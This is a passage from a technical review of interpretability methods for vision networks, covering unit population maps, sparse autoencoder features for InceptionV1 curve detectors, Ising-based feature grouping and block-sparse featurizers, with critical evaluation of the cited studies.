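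In the convolutional layers, units from the same channel tended to stay together, with some mixing between channels. The readout layer split into separate clusters, almost always one per channel. Because the factorisation had removed preferred direction, these channels must differ in more than preferred direction. The output layer formed a continuum, like the cortex, though many of its units responded more briefly than real neurons do.

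In 2025, Bertram and colleagues traced part of the mixing in the convolutional layers to padding around the edges of the feature maps. One arm of their map of units held units from several channels that responded strongly to everything, and it disappeared when they sampled only central units. They kept the edge units in their main analysis because padding is part of the network's normal operation. The 2026 paper also warns against reading the smooth maps of some early layers as evidence of a code like the cortex's, since simple features and these edge effects can explain the smoothness.

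### Changing the stimuli

A map can only separate units that respond differently to the chosen stimuli. If one unit detects faces and another detects wheels, but both respond weakly to every grating and dot pattern, the map may place them side by side. The patterns in these studies, like the gratings in *IRIS*, contain no curved lines.

Bertram and colleagues checked whether their stimuli drive the foundation model adequately. They recorded activations in every layer they studied while the model processed the test patterns, and again during 100 seconds of natural video from its training data set. The activations were similar in size. At the output, the test patterns and moving noise also gave similar distributions of orientation and direction selectivity. Dyballa and colleagues had made a simpler check on ResNet-50, which responded to the patterns about as strongly as to natural scenes and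 classified the patterns with confidence.

These checks rule out nearly silent layers, but they don't show that the patterns reveal the differences between units that matter for photographs, because two sets of images can produce equally strong activity in different units.

A better test is to rebuild the map with other stimuli. Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) did this for the mouse in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, using recordings from the Allen Institute. The stimuli were 40 drifting and 120 stationary gratings, with no moving dots. The map of 1,261 neurons from the primary visual cortex was again continuous, and so were the maps of five higher visual areas. This makes it unlikely that the first result depended on one laboratory's equipment or set of patterns. But gratings made up a large part of the first set and all of the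 second, and Dyballa and colleagues accept that untested stimuli could still reveal clusters. They use "continuous" only to describe maps in which they saw no clearly separated groups and properties varied smoothly. The cortical maps have five or six dimensions, and the researchers chose the two-dimensional views that best showed this smooth variation.

They left natural scenes out of the maps because neurons with receptive fields in different places respond to different parts of a photograph, such as a patch of sky or the edge of a roof. This problem is much easier to avoid in a classifier. A researcher can test only the central unit of each channel, as Pospisil and colleagues did with AlexNet's convolutional layers, so that all the tested units respond to the same part of the picture. A map of a classifier could then use photographs, drawn curves or both.

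### Shifted copies of one filter

The choice of units matters as much as the choice of stimuli. Bertram and colleagues favored active units, but they also tried random sampling and larger samples, and report no qualitative change in the maps, although samples of more than 2,000 units made the clusters harder to separate. However, a random sample of 2,000 units from a layer with 200 channels contains about ten units from each channel.

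The clustering of those units is expected because they share a filter. When a repeating pattern drifts across the whole image, their responses are the same except for slight shifts in time and edge effects.

The twelve-unit orientation family shows how much this can affect the map. Suppose each unit is a separate channel and the experimenter leaves preferred orientation in the analysis. With one unit per channel, the map has twelve evenly spaced points on a ring. With 50 copies of each unit, it has 600 points in twelve tight clumps, and each unit's 49 nearest neighbours are its own copies. An algorithm that links only close neighbours may then leave the clumps unconnected. The map then looks like a set of discrete types instead of a continuum, even though the tuning curves are the same.

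Neurons in the cortex do not share weights in this way, so each of the 640 cortical neurons was a separate sample of what the cortex can do, whereas 2,000 units from 40 channels sample only 40 filters. The retina is closer to a convolutional network because it repeats each cell type across its surface. Some of the resemblance between retinas and classifiers therefore comes from this repetition and would exist whatever the networks had learned.

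Dyballa and colleagues recognise that the clusters correspond to channels, and they attribute the gaps to their finding that activity in different channels was largely uncorrelated. This evidence is relevant, but low correlation between most pairs is compatible with a continuum. In the twelve-unit family, each unit shares no active angle with seven of the other eleven, yet the family forms an unbroken ring because neighbours overlap. A map with one central unit per channel would be a fairer comparison with the cortex if it had enough channels to show whether the gaps fill in.

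The foundation model offers a partial test of whether shifted copies of units contribute to the clusters. Bertram and colleagues took 50 units per channel in both the convolutional layers and the readout, but only the readout split almost completely by channel, so copies alone do not always produce isolated clusters. Padding explains some of the mixing in the other layers, but not necessarily all of it. At the output, each unit predicts one recorded neuron with its own weights, so there are no shifted copies, and the map is continuous. This fits the view that copies contribute to the clusters, but training also pushed these units to imitate neurons from a part of the brain whose own map is continuous, which could also explain the result.

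## Sparse autoencoder features as overlapping detectors

The population maps treat each unit as one detector, but a polysemantic unit such as 4e:55 behaves like several. Gorton describes such units as a significant barrier to the original project of explaining InceptionV1 unit by unit. Researchers now look instead for *directions* in activation space (fixed combinations of many units), usually with a sparse autoencoder.

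### How a sparse autoencoder works

A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network can encode more properties than it has units by giving each property its own combination of units. Suppose a cat sets two units to (1, 0), a car sets them to (0, 1) and a curve sets them to (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to two unrelated things, but the three pairs point in different directions, so the two units together distinguish them. This works only if the three rarely occur together, because a cat and a car in the same place would give (1, 1), which points the same way as a curve.

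A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe it as an encoding step, a decoding step and a loss:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_N|)

Here x is the list of unit activations at one position in the image. The encoder turns x into a list f, which is usually several times longer, and the decoder is trained to rebuild x from f. Each entry of f is the activation of one *feature*, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty has to account for their length. Otherwise training could lower the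 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The sparsity penalty leads the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for the curve. An autoencoder with only the cat and car directions can reconstruct (0.7, 0.7) exactly, but the two activations add up to 1.4. A third direction, halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with a single activation of 0.99, which lowers the penalty.

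### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of InceptionV1's first five layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Training ran for about 500 passes through the data, or 5 billion activations. The first layer's autoencoder had twice as many features as the layer had units. The ratio was four for the next two layers and eight for 3a and 3b.

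In 3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found that the curve units were concentrated. To test the curve features, Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations between those the known units cover, and the radial tuning curves show that they filled several of these gaps.

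The plots give activations in standard deviations, which makes it hard to compare the heights of features and units. A detector that has an activation of 10 in 10 percent of cases and 0 otherwise peaks at 3.3 standard deviations. If it is active in only 1 percent of cases, the same activation is 10 standard deviations. The sparsity penalty encourages rare activation, which alone can make a feature look stronger than a unit. The scale does not affect the positions of the peaks, which show that the gaps are filled.

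The autoencoders also split polysemantic units. Unit 376 in 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary feature from one specific to fur. Earlier researchers could not categorise one unit in the second layer. An autoencoder split it into several features, for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns.

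The "double curve" unit 3b:359 split less cleanly, into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with larger sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the decomposition depends on the size of the penalty. A stronger penalty favours separate single-curve features, but later layers might still use the two curves together.

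Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. The study was also limited to one branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of 3b, many features were spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The original features remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss other features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

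### Finding rotated copies automatically

Cammarata and colleagues had to recognise by eye that ten units were rotated copies of one design. Gorton (2024) automates this step in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds several sets of activations from one set of features. Gorton made 32 versions of each photograph by rotating it in steps of 22.5 degrees and mirroring the results. The encoder receives 3b activations from one position in the original photograph only. The decoder has to use the resulting features to predict the activations at the corresponding position in all 32 versions.

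Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of decoder weights, one per version. For a curve feature, the first block contains the pattern of 3b activations for the curve as it is, the next block the pattern after a turn of 22.5 degrees, and so on. Rotating the feature amounts to shifting its blocks around the circle. Gorton measures the similarity of features i and j by trying every rotation and reflection g and keeping the best match:

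S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' decoder weights. The cosine is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two curve features that are perfect copies of each other, 90 degrees apart, thus have a similarity of 1. Unlike the step that removed preferred direction from the mouse maps, this calculation need not lose the angle, because the best-matching rotation gives the difference in orientation to the nearest 22.5 degrees.

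When Gorton plotted the features by this similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had proposed for the layer. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct groups. However, Gorton compared these by plain cosine similarity, without trying rotations, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the features.

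Comparing the blocks within a single feature shows its rotational symmetry. The blocks of curve features matched only after a full 360-degree rotation, while those of a line feature also matched after 180 degrees. A curve detector with an echo should show a partial match at 180 degrees.

### Why sparse codes tile a curve

Like the curve units, each new feature covers a limited range of orientations and overlaps with its neighbours. The sparsity penalty tends to produce this arrangement whenever the activations lie on a curved manifold. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder has N evenly spaced directions. If it rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions, the sum of the two activations averages

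tan(π/N) / (π/N)

which is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each extra direction makes the code a little cheaper, although two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the plane. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle and found this *tiling*. With more features, each was active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of them.

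Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, had derived tiling from a different goal, as an explanation for place cells and similar neurons. In their model, similar inputs should produce similar outputs. For inputs x and outputs y, the model minimises

½ Σ (xₜ·xₛ − α − yₜ·yₛ)², with no output below zero

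where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs t and s, and α is a similarity threshold. If two inputs are less similar than α, the best value for yₜ·yₛ would be negative. Outputs that are never negative can only bring it down to zero, which happens when no unit is active for both inputs. Dissimilar inputs therefore activate separate sets of units, while similar inputs share some.

For inputs on a ring, Sengupta and colleagues show that a simplified version of this objective leads to the idealised tuning curve from the start of the report, a cosine lowered by a constant and cut off at zero. The threshold α determines the half-width of the field, which was 45 degrees in that example. Solving their condition for the ring gives a half-width of 90 degrees at α = 0, 45 degrees at α ≈ 0.66 and 22.5 degrees at α ≈ 0.91.

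Tiling does not require a perfect ring, since the fields stayed localised when Sengupta and colleagues replaced the circle with the outline of a rabbit. When they concentrated the inputs around four angles, the overlapping fields gradually separated into clusters. A variant of the method, given 100 pictures of a teapot from different angles, produced units that tiled the viewing angle. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes tiling as soft clustering, in which a stimulus can belong partly to several clusters. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) also reports localised fields on rings, using a newer learning algorithm.

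These models have no decoder and do not minimise reconstruction error, so the derivation does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders. It does show that tiling can arise when outputs cannot be negative and there is pressure to use separate units for dissimilar inputs.

In both models, the researcher's choices affect how finely the features divide the manifold. The number of curve features an autoencoder finds in 3b therefore depends on the size of its feature list and on λ, as well as on InceptionV1. The gaps in orientation that Gorton filled are better evidence about the network, because a feature can respond selectively to an orientation only if the activations carry information about it.

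Tiling a manifold can also use up features needed to represent other properties. Michaud and colleagues simulated how an autoencoder should divide its features between one common manifold, which keeps benefiting from finer tiling, and many rarer properties that need one feature each. With 100 million features available, the simulated autoencoder represented only 3 million distinct properties, because nearly all the other features went to tiling the manifold.

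They leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. One likely reason is that a ReLU encoder switches a feature on when a weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold, so a feature active within 22.5 degrees of its preferred angle at radius 1 would be active within about 62 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. If stronger contrast moves a curve's activations further from the origin, the same limit would apply in an image classifier.

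### Capture, shattering and dilution

An activation vector in a real layer usually reflects several properties at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this as an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds present

where mᵢ is a position on manifold i and fᵢ places that position in activation space. For a red arc at 30 degrees, x would be the sum of a point on an orientation loop and a point on a hue loop. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the older idea that each concept has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

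They distinguish three ways features can represent one of these manifolds. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features acts as coordinates for the whole manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so two features can capture it if the decoder adds a suitable constant. Without that constant, a circle around the origin needs at least three directions, because feature activations cannot be negative and two directions at right angles reach only a quarter of it. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap. In *dilution*, several features are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group accounts for the whole.

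| | Features per manifold | Active at one point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the dimensions of its subspace | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, overlapping with those at nearby points | Mixed |

The couplings in the last column come from a statistical model of which features are active together, explained below.

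Bhalla and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from eight types of known manifold, namely circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each type, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each test vector was the sum of points from four manifolds plus a tiny amount of noise. The autoencoders had 512 features and, unlike Gorton's, enforced sparsity by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of nine values of k from 3 to 25.

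To measure capture, they chose the few features whose directions best explained a manifold's true contribution to the data. They rebuilt the contribution from those features alone and calculated the share of its variance that the reconstruction recovered. This share peaked near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared many features. At high k, the autoencoders showed dilution, with many redundant features active at each point.

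The peak at 4 is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The manifolds lie in subspaces of 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once takes ten or eleven active features. With k = 4, each manifold gets only one on average. Bhalla and colleagues also measured how clearly features group by manifold. The grouping was clearest at k between about 8 and 16, which fits the definition better. The behaviour at low k also does not fit clean shattering, because features shared between unrelated manifolds do not divide one manifold into patches. The study shows that k strongly affects how an autoencoder represents a manifold, but the boundaries between the regimes depend on the measure used.

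The benchmark is also less crowded than a real layer is likely to be. The 48 subspaces need about 126 dimensions in total, so they could fit in the 128 available without overlapping. They overlap because their orientations are random.

### Grouping features by how they fire together

If an autoencoder has tiled a manifold, someone has to find out which features belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues do this with a *pairwise Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, then fit

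p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

to the observed patterns of activity, with the first sum running over pairs of features and the second over single features. The fields hᵢ absorb how often each feature is active. A feature that is active for almost every input co-occurs with everything, but the model can explain this with a large field and couplings near zero. The couplings Jᵢⱼ describe the dependence that remains between two features when the state of all the others is known. If features A and B are active together only because both depend on a third feature in the model, their coupling is zero.

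If two features are each active for 10 percent of inputs and are independent, both are active for 1 percent of inputs and their coupling is zero. The coupling is about 0.71 if both are active for 5 percent of inputs, and about −0.63 if both are active for only 0.1 percent. It is positive when the features are active together more often than independent features would be, as expected if they jointly form coordinates for a manifold. Two features for different orientations have a negative coupling when each input contains a single arc, because they are rarely active together. Orientation and hue features have couplings near zero if hue varies independently of orientation.

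Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by the absolute size of their couplings, so that strong exclusion counts as much as strong co-occurrence. They check whether each group's activations vary mainly along a few directions. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding from each group reproduced the manifolds' shapes.

Grouping features by how similar their decoder directions are, as an alternative, can separate features that represent the same circle. If two features capture the circle as coordinates, their directions may be at right angles, just like those of two unrelated features. If features tile the circle, those a quarter turn apart are also at right angles, and opposite ones have a cosine of −1. Linking neighbours could still recover a dense tiling, since neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.97 with 24 features, but with four features the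 cosine is 0.

Five designs of sparse autoencoder all showed dilution when applied to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They took far more features to explain a manifold, such as the one for days of the week, than its dimensions require. Single features had local tuning curves, and the tuning of some features for years repeated every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues also compared five ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The groups were clearest with Ising couplings and with a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed. The test used too few features to show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity. On a full autoencoder, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

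Two features can have a strong negative coupling without sharing a manifold. For example, features for goldfish and school buses could be negatively coupled only because no photograph in the dataset contains both. The check on the group's activations may catch some of these cases.

Bhalla and colleagues warn that features of *mixed selectivity*, which respond to parts of several manifolds, make the recovery unreliable. For example, a feature active both for arcs near 30 degrees and for red surfaces is coupled to features of both families and can join them into one group. Dilution, which the researchers found in real autoencoders, adds to the problem because the couplings within a true group then have both signs and may form no clear cluster. They call grouping features after training a workaround. Goodfire, the company that led the work, likewise doubts that this is the most efficient approach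 in its account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* It has also developed block-sparse featurizers, which learn small subspaces from the start instead of assembling them from single directions.

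## Recovering the curve family as one feature

In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Goodfire's researchers report that one group of directions learned by their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) can represent every orientation of a curve in InceptionV1, whereas covering that range takes several curve units or several autoencoder features.

### From directions to blocks

A BSF has G *blocks*, each with b directions that span a small subspace. It rebuilds an activation vector x as

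x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates, one per direction. The encoder computes the coordinates of every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The *norm* of a block with coordinates c₁ to c_b is

‖z_g‖ = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_b²)

With b = 1, the BSF is a sparse autoencoder whose activations can be negative.

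Suppose a block with two coordinates represents the orientation of an arc. A clear arc at 53 degrees gives (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1. A fainter arc at the same angle gives (0.3, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.5. A clear arc at 143 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6), which also has a norm of 1. The norm therefore measures how strongly a curve is present, and the direction of the vector gives the curve's orientation. A single tuned unit has one number for both, so a low activation can come from a faint arc at the preferred angle or a clear arc at another angle.

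The BSF has no ReLU because the position's coordinates can be positive or negative. A ReLU would turn (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), which looks like a fainter arc at 90 degrees.

Rotating a block's axes changes its coordinates but not its norm or its contribution to x̂, so a single coordinate means nothing on its own. To display a block, the researchers use the axes along which its contributions vary most. They compare the norm to the response of a complex cell, which discards the exact position of a line, though a BSF also keeps that position.

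The researchers built three versions of the BSF. The *Vanilla* BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately. The *Grassmannian* BSF keeps the directions within a block at right angles and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor. The *Group Lasso* BSF replaces the fixed k with a learned threshold t for each block. It multiplies the block's coordinates by max(0, 1 − t/‖z_g‖), so they become zero when the block's norm is below t.

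The case for blocks starts from the assumption that activations are additive mixtures of manifolds. A sparse code should then pay once for each manifold present, however many coordinates it takes to locate the point on it. An ordinary autoencoder pays for every active direction, which leads to tiling. Under a simple probabilistic version of the assumption, the researchers show that the most probable code minimises

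½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The proof does not show that real activations have this structure.

### A test with known manifolds

The researchers first built artificial data from 128 known factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the factors were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data vector was the sum of points from four factors, without noise. The factors' subspaces have 237 dimensions in total, so some of them must overlap.

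For each factor, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted when the factor was present. They then measured how much of the factor's contribution m this block recovered by itself:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̂ is the block's contribution and m̄ the average of m. The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on average. A calculation that used the true active subspaces reached 0.99, which serves as the ceiling. A standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though the test let it combine as many of its best-fitting features as the factor's subspace has dimensions.

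These conditions suit the BSF because the data follow its assumptions exactly and each score comes from the best settings in a sweep. For the Vanilla BSF, the best setting kept four blocks active, the true number of factors.

Two later studies repeated the test. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used the released code and matched blocks to factors on separate data. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained only the Grassmannian version and also tried two ways of grouping the autoencoder's features after training.

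| Method | Original test | Chang and Krutsylo | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.97 | – |
| Group Lasso BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features grouped afterwards | – | – | 0.60 and 0.65 |

Jerpelea and Ananthram confirm that the BSF recovers the factors better than the autoencoder, but grouping the autoencoder's features closes more than half of the gap. Grouping is less reliable when factors tend to occur together, where its scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59 while the BSF's stayed at 0.77.

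The Goodfire researchers used the Grassmannian version of the BSF on InceptionV1's curves. This version did worse in both later studies than in the original. Jerpelea and Ananthram's equations omit the learned scale factor, which may explain part of their lower score.

### One block for every orientation

For InceptionV1, the researchers gave each block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. Following Cammarata and colleagues, they rotated drawn curves through 360 degrees. One block stayed active at every orientation, so its radial tuning curve covers the whole circle, whereas the curve for each unit or autoencoder feature covers only a narrow wedge.

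The block's contribution m depends on the angle θ of the curve and returns to its starting value after a full turn. The researchers therefore split it into *Fourier harmonics*, components that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)], for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

where each a_ω and b_ω is a fixed vector. The first harmonic accounts for 59 percent of the variance of m, the second for 18 percent and the third for 12 percent.

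An arc at 20 degrees and the same arc turned to 200 degrees are as far apart as possible in the first harmonic, where (cos θ, sin θ) is (0.94, 0.34) for one and (−0.94, −0.34) for the other. In the second harmonic, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) is (0.77, 0.64) for both, so a curve is treated like a straight bar, which looks the same after a half turn. The third harmonic repeats every 120 degrees.

Olah and colleagues observed that some families of curve units repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. *Structuring Sparsity* proposes that this happens because these units read the second harmonic. A blog post on the same work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* by Fel, Kowal and Byun, presents this explanation as settled.

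The shared symmetry is weak evidence that the units respond to the second harmonic, because any response that repeats exactly every 180 degrees contains only even harmonics, whatever produces it. A real test would be to remove the second harmonic from the activations and check whether the units lose their response, but the researchers do not report one. The order of the layers may also be a problem. Cammarata and colleagues found echoes in conv2d2 and 3a, which come before 3b. If the block describes 3b, these earlier units help produce the activations it describes, so they cannot take input from them.

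### What the closed loop adds

When a stimulus returns to its starting point, any continuous response to it does too, so even an untrained network's activations would trace a closed path as an arc turned through 360 degrees. The researchers show that the block's path winds once in the plane of the first harmonic, twice in that of the second and three times in that of the third. This follows from the definition of a harmonic and would hold for any response that contains all three.

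The concentration of variance in a few harmonics shows that the response changes smoothly with the angle, but ordinary bell-shaped tuning curves also concentrate their variance this way. The idealised tuning curve used earlier, which falls to zero 45 degrees from its peak, has 46 percent of its variance in the first harmonic, 32 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third. A family of evenly spaced copies has the same percentages, although none of its units has an echo.

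| Share of variance (%) | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Idealised bell-shaped tuning curve | 46 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

The raw response is close to what bell-shaped tuning alone would produce. The second harmonic is real, but explaining it does not require a separate code for orientation that ignores which way the curve bulges.

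For the control in the table, the researchers kept the first harmonic of the response, replaced everything else with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The measured second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times as strong as in this control, so the block did not create them from noise.

This is an easy test to pass. The noise is independent at each of 1,800 angles, so its variance spreads over about 900 harmonics, while the variance of any smooth response is concentrated in the first few. A family of units with plain bell-shaped responses would pass too. An untrained network would be a more demanding control.

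A single block covers the whole sweep, which is better evidence than the loop. The BSF's training objective doesn't involve orientation, yet the block represents together what an autoencoder divides among many features. But the ten curve units in 3b span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block has room for all of them and for unrelated features. Activity at every orientation also doesn't show that the block is inactive when an image contains no curve.

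The harmonic analysis and the null baseline both use drawn curves, and the researchers report no equivalent check with natural images. They could rotate photographs, as Cammarata and colleagues did, to see whether the same harmonics appear. Testing the block on photographs without curves would show how selective it is.

The researchers conclude that orientation is divided among many features because of the autoencoder, not the network. This is reasonable for the autoencoder's features, whose number depends on its settings. The conclusion doesn't apply to the ten curve units, because the network computes each of them with its own weights and ReLU, and later layers receive them as separate inputs. The block describes what these units encode together, and the tuning curves show which orientations each unit responds to.

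### How many dimensions a block uses

A block need not use all its dimensions. The researchers measure how many it effectively uses with the *stable rank*, which is the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along the strongest direction. A perfect circle has a stable rank of 2, and a block that used 16 dimensions equally would have a stable rank of 16. The curve block's stable rank should be about 3.4 if the path within each harmonic is circular, because the strongest direction then carries half of the first harmonic's 59 percent of the variance.

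In DINOv3, the average stable rank levels off near 3 even when blocks have 16 dimensions. The researchers conclude that the model's concepts typically have two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising because photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. In its appendix, *Structuring Sparsity* also reports the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and gives weaker directions more weight. By this measure, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks use 60 to 66 percent of their 16 dimensions, or about ten, while Group Lasso blocks use fewer than three. The figure of "two to four" is therefore the number of directions that dominate a block, and the block can use far more.

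The stable rank also varies between models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in a model that controls robots. Chang and Krutsylo warn that three-dimensional plots of a block's contributions leave out the remaining variance and cannot establish a concept's dimension or topology.

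### Counting bits

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error cannot show whether blocks are a better description than single directions. The researchers instead estimate how many bits it would take to transmit an activation vector at a fixed accuracy:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

The first term is the amount of information needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. The next two terms are the amounts needed to encode the active coordinates and the reconstruction error. The last is the amount needed to encode the directions, divided across N activation vectors.

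Identifying the active blocks takes fewer bits than identifying the active directions individually. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder with the same 12,288 directions and 48 of them active needs about 449 bits to specify which ones are active.

On DINOv3, the Grassmannian BSF needed the fewest bits with two to four dimensions per block. It beat the one-dimensional version at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. This result depends on several assumptions.

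The main comparison lets the code lose 20 percent of the variance, because a loss of that size barely affects classification and segmentation with DINOv3's activations. Depth estimation tolerates a loss of only about 10 percent, but the researchers report similar results for the comparison at that level.

The first term also assumes that every combination of active features is equally likely. Bhalla and colleagues found strong couplings between the features that tile a manifold, and a code that exploited these couplings would need fewer bits. In the extreme case where the 48 directions always appeared in the same groups of three, naming them would take 148 bits, just as with blocks. The bit count for the coordinates errs in the other direction, because it depends only on their variances. A thin ring is assigned as many bits as a filled cloud with the same spread, which overstates the bits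 needed for curved manifolds.

The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Each published curve keeps G and k fixed while the block dimension grows. A BSF with three-dimensional blocks therefore has three times as many directions as the autoencoder on the same curve, but needs the same number of bits to identify its active blocks. Its advantage on that curve comes from a smaller residual rather than from the shorter code for identifying blocks that motivates the argument. Comparing the two at equal numbers of directions and active coordinates would test the argument more directly.

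The result is also weaker for the Vanilla BSF, whose best block dimension was 1, 2 or 3, depending on the settings. With a dimension of 1, the model is an ordinary autoencoder with signed activations. The researchers note that the minima are shallow and consider only the direction of the effect reliable.

### Lighting in DINOv3

In the lighting test, the researchers looked for a block that tracks a physical property regardless of the object. They rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then trained a Grassmannian BSF with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3's final layer and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the sun's position across all twelve objects.

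One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for every model. At each height of the sun, the norm of the sunlight block followed the true amount of light as the sun moved around the object.

The blocks are unlikely to respond to just one particular shape, because the result was consistent across twelve objects. But the researchers searched the whole dictionary for the best match and do not report testing the two blocks on objects left out of the search. More sunlight also makes an object's surface brighter in the image, so a block that responds to brightness could produce the same curve. Testing the blocks on dark objects in strong light and pale objects in weak light would distinguish a response to sunlight from a response to surface brightness.

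The test is also limited as evidence for manifolds, because the norm is a single number and an autoencoder feature could track the amount of light just as well. The researchers say an autoencoder would split lighting into many features, but they do not report running one on these images. The direction of the sun would be a better test of position within a block, because it varies around a circle, like the orientation of a curve.

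### When one manifold needs two blocks

Giving a block enough dimensions for a manifold does not guarantee that training will put the whole manifold there. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same artificial data with different random seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block each. The other shapes, including circles, were in one block in some runs and split in others, usually between exactly two blocks. Every factor was recovered in a single block in at least one run.

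The two blocks tend to cover directions at right angles to each other. For a circle, block A might hold cos θ and block B sin θ. The norm of A is then |cos θ|, which peaks at 0 and 180 degrees and falls to zero at 90, so it no longer measures whether a curve is present. The norm also repeats every 180 degrees, even if no unit in the network does, because training split the circle between the two blocks.

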